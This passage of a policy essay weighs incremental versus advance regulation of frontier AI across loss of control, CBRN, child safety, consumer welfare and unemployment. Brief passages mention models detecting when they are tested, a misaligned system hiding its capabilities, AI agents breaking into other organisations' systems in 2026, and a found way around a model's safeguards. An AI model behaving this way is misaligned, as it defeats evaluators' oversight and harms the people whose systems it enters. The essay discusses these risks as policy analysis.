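If this argument is right, the official does not need the weights and forecasts that made the comprehensive method hard. But each of its premises is true of some of the five problems and doubtful for others.

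### How soon does feedback come?

Suppose 10% of ChatGPT's replies to users who show signs of suicidal planning are harmful, and OpenAI has a fix that may cut this to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, OpenAI would need to check about 3,200 conversations with the fix and 3,200 without it. It estimated in October 2025 that more than a million users a week have such conversations, so it could collect enough of them in about an hour.

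Suppose a government starts screening DNA orders to cut the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 1% to 0.5%. Judging only by the number of epidemics, officials would need 299 years without one just to rule out the original 1% at 95% confidence.

Officials do have other evidence. They can send fake orders for dangerous DNA to suppliers and learn within weeks how many get through. This shows whether screening catches what it should, but not how many attacks it prevents. Tests of AI models can provide similar feedback on loss of control, but the results are less trustworthy because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. DNA suppliers could also spot fake orders, but they aren't getting steadily better at it.

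Payroll records provide monthly feedback on jobs, but they don't show how much of a change is due to AI. A wage insurance scheme would quickly produce evidence about whether its recipients find work, while a policy meant to prevent displacement might take years to evaluate.

### Can people correct their mistakes?

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) calls the problems of social policy "wicked", unlike the "tame" problems that science handles well. One reason it gives is that planners can't try out a solution without lasting consequences. A city that builds a motorway to see how it works can't undo the effects by removing it, because by then people have moved house and shops have closed.

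All five AI problems are wicked in this sense, since a policy that fails will have hurt someone. A regulator that waits to see whether a chatbot's new safeguards work is experimenting on teenagers, and any correction will come too late for those who die. Society can still correct a mistake that kills some of its members, unless the mistake leads to a permanent loss of control over AI.

Slow correction can be nearly as bad as none. If a problem doubles in size every *d* months and a correction takes *L* months, then by the time the correction arrives the problem has grown by a factor of

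2<sup>L/d</sup>

If a correction takes 18 months, a problem that doubles every two years grows 1.7-fold in that time, and one that doubles every six months grows eightfold. A small step designed for the original problem might by then be far too small.

Policies can also be hard to undo. Pal considers reversibility one of the weaker assumptions in Lindblom's theory, because later research on path dependency has challenged it. Once a rule exists, people arrange their businesses and careers around it and will fight to keep it. Rittel and Webber also worried that improving a small part of a system can make the whole harder to change. For example, if a regulator gets companion apps to add break reminders, the apps may become respectable, and it may be harder to ask later whether children should use them at all.

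But Rittel and Webber's argument doesn't support planning everything in advance. They thought that nobody could describe a policy problem definitively, and that a society whose members hold different values has no indisputable public good for a planner to maximise.

### Who speaks for whom?

Children can't vote or hire lobbyists, but parents, state attorneys general and groups like Common Sense Media speak for them, and both chambers of Congress have passed bills to protect them.

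Consumers are in a weaker position than their numbers suggest. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. In the earlier illustration, a three-month delay to a new model cost each user $15. Hardly anyone would go to a meeting over $15, but a developer with billions at stake can employ a whole team of lobbyists. (Lawyers can partly fill the gap by suing on behalf of all subscribers together, as they did in September.)

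Unions speak mostly for workers who already have jobs. Graduates whom employers never hired have no union and often don't know that AI had anything to do with it. Future people can't speak for themselves, so groups that worry about extinction speak for them, with donors' money and some guesswork about what they would want. But a loss of control over AI could also kill people alive today, who can lobby for themselves if they believe in the danger.

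Lindblom later came to doubt that the watchdogs were evenly matched. In his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*, he argued that business had far more influence on government than other groups. The companies that make frontier AI models also hold much of the evidence about those models, which makes the imbalance worse.

Even if every interest had an equally good watchdog, the test of agreement could keep policy from improving. In the earlier example, three people adopting five measures one at a time would have stopped after two, although all three would have been better off with all five. People taking small steps can reach a package like that only if someone first looks further ahead.

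### Inertia, and Lindblom's reply

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror thought Lindblom had provided a scientific excuse for inertia. In a 1964 article, he argued that small steps are good enough only when present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same.

Consumer protection comes closest to meeting Dror's conditions. Fraud is an old problem, agencies have long experience of it, and the law forbids deception whether or not AI is involved. Loss of control meets none of the conditions, because there was hardly any existing policy to improve, the systems that might cause it change every few months, and researchers are still inventing ways to prevent it. Unemployment falls in between, because unemployment insurance works reasonably well but wasn't designed for a permanent fall in the demand for labour.

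Lindblom replied to his critics in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979) that the size of a step doesn't determine the speed of change. Small steps provoke less opposition, so a government can take them quickly, and a fast series of them can transform a policy sooner than a big reform that comes once in a generation. An agency that tightened a limit by 10% every month would cut it to 28% of its original level within a year. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* defends him in the same way, arguing that Dror and Etzioni confused incrementalism with conservatism.

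He blamed slow change in America on the many people who can veto a law. Even if he is right, AI laws would still face those vetoes. An AI agency with authority to revise its own rules could take small steps quickly. But if each step needs a new act of Congress, small steps may take as long as large ones.

In 1979 Lindblom also conceded that bargaining between interests works badly on the largest questions, such as the distribution of wealth and power, and he wanted some analysts to speculate about distant possibilities. By then his views were fairly close to those of his critic Amitai Etzioni.

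### Two cameras

In 1967 Etzioni proposed a compromise called mixed scanning. He imagined a weather satellite with two cameras, one covering the whole sky in little detail and the other taking close-ups of areas that the first camera's images showed to be worth examining. A government could likewise review all its problems briefly and study only a few in depth. Etzioni also separated fundamental decisions, which set a direction, from the incremental ones that prepare for them or carry them out. Whether to allow the training of systems much more capable than people is a fundamental decision. Until it is settled, it is hard to get right an incremental decision such as how many days a company must wait before using a new model for research.

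Writing about the energy crisis of the 1970s, Etzioni accepted that small steps might be "the genius of democracy" in most circumstances, but added that "to try to muddle through a hurricane is folly".

For frontier AI, the first step might be a yearly report on all five problems, and the second a few detailed investigations of whatever looked worst. This is much less work than comparing every package of measures, but the report could miss something important. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its own models, for example, missed one.

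Hybrids like this have done better than pure incrementalism. Jonathan Bendor's *Incrementalism* (2015) finds that Lindblom's objections to comprehensive analysis have grown stronger since 1959, but that hardly anyone still uses his whole strategy. Its individual techniques are thriving in many applied fields, often combined with calculating the best option, a step Lindblom's official was supposed to skip.

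### Prepare now, regulate later

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) sets out the most developed plan for governing frontier AI step by step. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending very heavily on the ability to regulate well later. They assume that within ten years AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows what such systems will be like, that governments will have to oversee them somehow, and that the institutions to do this take years to build.

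Winter and Bullock's case against regulating early rests mostly on past examples. In 1992 Congress passed a home taping law that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model whose base model's final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models count as frontier and update the definition as technology changes. They also favor if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs.

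In the meantime, governments would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies guard against theft, and hire many more experts. None of this has to slow companies down much. For example, the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months.

Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on all this. They argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify a measure's cost. But that depends on how large the benefit would be. Skilled staff are also limited. If a government has ten people who can test a frontier model, it still has to decide what they should test.

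The plan works only if the government gets a warning in time. The illustration below assumes a 20% chance that a serious danger is real. Heavy rules cost a lot but prevent most of the damage. A government with good capacity can also prevent much of the damage if it gets that warning.

| Strategy (illustration) | Cost now | Average damage if the danger is real | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
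| Heavy rules now | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Build capacity, warning always in time | 10 | 300 | 70 |
| Build capacity, warning in time half the time | 10 | 650 | 140 |

With these numbers, building capacity is better than heavy rules only if the warning comes in time in at least 64% of cases. That seems quite likely for job losses but very uncertain for loss of control, particularly if a misaligned system has reason to hide what it can do.

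Winter and Bullock also don't propose wider emergency powers, which a sudden loss of control might require. They acknowledge that the classic catastrophes call for quick action by the executive, but they worry that governments might abuse such powers. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which, they think, officials appeared to be using emergency and national security powers to punish a company over a contract. The risk of abuse is a good reason for caution, but without wider powers the government would have plenty of information and expertise in an emergency and possibly no legal way to use them quickly.

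In a shorter version of the essay, Bullock (2026) recommends the plan even to people who want strict rules, because it would improve on the status quo. That is true as long as legislators don't treat a well-funded testing centre as a reason to put off everything else.

### Stages that don't last

Amodei's move from transparency rules to mandatory tests is another way of going step by step. Anthropic backed transparency laws in California and New York, then in Illinois in early 2026. By June 2026, Amodei wanted mandatory tests like those for aircraft. He thought stricter measures might follow if AI came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material, but he did not want to adopt them before the evidence supported them.

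His best argument for stages comes from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He says that when the company commits itself to a fixed list of requirements for future models, those that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than Congress can amend a statute. (It can also rewrite the policy when a requirement becomes inconvenient, which is one reason to want a statute.)

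But the stages have been very short. California's transparency law had been in force for only five months when Amodei called for binding tests, and he worried that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. By September he was calling for a slowdown, and Congress had not yet passed a law requiring the tests. By Winter and Bullock's count, only 27 bills became law in 2023. If each stage has to wait for evidence and then for Congress, the law will probably stay a stage or two behind.

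### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology even after it works. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted developers, arguing that such restrictions are hard to enforce and that one failure can do enormous damage if everyone depends on a few developers.

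Instead they want societies to become more resilient, able to absorb harm and recover from it whatever its source. They would counter phishing with email filters, for example, because a filter can stop a message whoever wrote it, whereas a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a swindler. Similarly, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens helps against epidemics, and unemployment insurance helps people withstand job loss. Much of this would be worth doing even if AI stopped improving.

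The argument is weaker for loss of control. Slow adoption gives banks and hospitals time to prepare, but the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did not depend on customers adopting them. The agents broke into other organisations' systems while their developers were still testing them. Resilience also requires defenders who can keep up with the threat, and people who fear superhuman AI doubt that defenders could.

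### Planned steps and improvisation

Bailey argues that the United States has been practicing "vibe policymaking", which he considers much worse than any of these plans. His main example is the order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two new models. Weeks later, the government still hadn't officially explained what led it to issue the order or to lift it. Anonymous officials and others attributed the order to Amazon's discovery of a way around one model's safeguards. But less capable models that had been public since October 2025 had the same weakness.

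Incrementalism can't fairly be blamed for this, because an order that makes a company withdraw its newest models within days is not a small step. Lindblom admitted in 1959 that practical people sometimes follow no systematic method. People outside the government also couldn't learn much from the order, because they didn't know what it was supposed to achieve. Pal argues that leaders who know little, want to look decisive and face few constraints are as likely to make a big gamble as a cautious adjustment. We can't tell whether that describes the officials involved in June without knowing their reasons.

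A government that plans its steps decides some things before a crisis. Bailey wants clear rules on who makes a decision, on what evidence, with what notice, and how a company can challenge it. He also wants a response ladder, in which evaluators would score the severity of a model's risks, much as security experts score software flaws, and each level would have a predefined response. A low score might require a report to the government, and a high score might require a delay to the model's release. The University of Utah advises people who muddle through to give a programme measures of success and review dates from the start, and to keep future options open.

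Going step by step can still fail if nobody can agree whether a model has crossed the threshold that triggers the next step. METR, for example, could say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Rules that depend on thresholds therefore need a default for uncertain cases. Anthropic used a cautious one for Claude Opus 4, applying stricter safeguards before anyone had proved that the model needed them. If a company could instead carry on until someone proved that its model had crossed the threshold, everyone else would bear the risk in the meantime.

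### Which problems can't wait?

Officials still have to decide which problems to act on before the evidence is complete. Waiting takes longer than it seems, because once the evidence is clear, the government has to write the law, hire staff and set up the scheme. If the evidence takes three years to become clear and the institutions take two years to build, a government that waits for the evidence before it starts building will have no protection for five years.

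A simple rule could go like this:

1. If society might not recover from what could happen during the wait, act now.
2. If it would recover, but a response would take more than a year to build, build it now and decide in advance what will switch it on.
3. Otherwise, start with small measures and adjust them as results come in.

The entries below are rough judgements about the United States.

| Problem | Would society recover? | Time until clear evidence | Time to build a response | What the rule recommends |
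|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Perhaps not | Possibly too long | 2–4 years | Act now |
| CBRN risk | Doubtful in the worst case | Unknown, if it takes an attack | 1–3 years | Act now |
| Child safety | Yes | Days for harmful replies, years for effects on suicide | Under a year | Start small and adjust |
| Consumer welfare | Yes | Weeks to months | Mostly exists already | Start small and adjust |
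| Mass unemployment | Probably | 1–3 years | 2–3 years | Build now, switch on later |

The rule covers when to act but not how drastically, so "act now" can mean something short of a ban. For CBRN risk it could mean compulsory screening of DNA orders, which in the earlier calculation was worth $1 billion a year even at the lower estimate of the risk. For loss of control it could mean binding tests and a legal power to halt a model.

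A trigger works best for unemployment. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government automatically send people money once the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Congress could set up wage insurance in the same way, with the staff and software ready and payments beginning only when job losses reach a certain level. The unemployment rate would be a poor trigger on its own, though, because it leaves out graduates who have given up looking for work. The share of young people with jobs would account for these graduates, but it also falls when more young people go to university.

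Many parents would object that society's ability to recover shouldn't decide the entry for child safety, because a child who dies doesn't recover. But if irreversible harm to one person were enough to trigger the first part of the rule, it would recommend acting before the evidence is in on nearly everything, including every new car and medicine. That is sometimes right, and governments do require tests of medicines before sale. A better reason to act quickly on child safety is that much of the evidence is already in. Policymakers can stop chatbots from giving teenagers instructions for self-harm without first knowing how many suicides chatbots cause, so going step by step is no reason to delay.

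The rule also helps show where Amodei disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, who would presumably write "yes" in the second column for loss of control. Under the rule, the government would then build its capacity to test and halt models but hold off on using it, which is close to what Winter and Bullock recommend. So all of them could agree that the government should hire testers this year, but still disagree about whether the testers should be able to block models.

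Acting early can also be a mistake that is hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented. One safeguard is to make an early measure expire after, say, three years unless Congress renews it. This suits a rule on companion apps reasonably well. It could be a bad idea for a power to halt dangerous models, because the many vetoes that make a law hard to pass would make it just as hard to renew, and the companies would know when it was due to expire.
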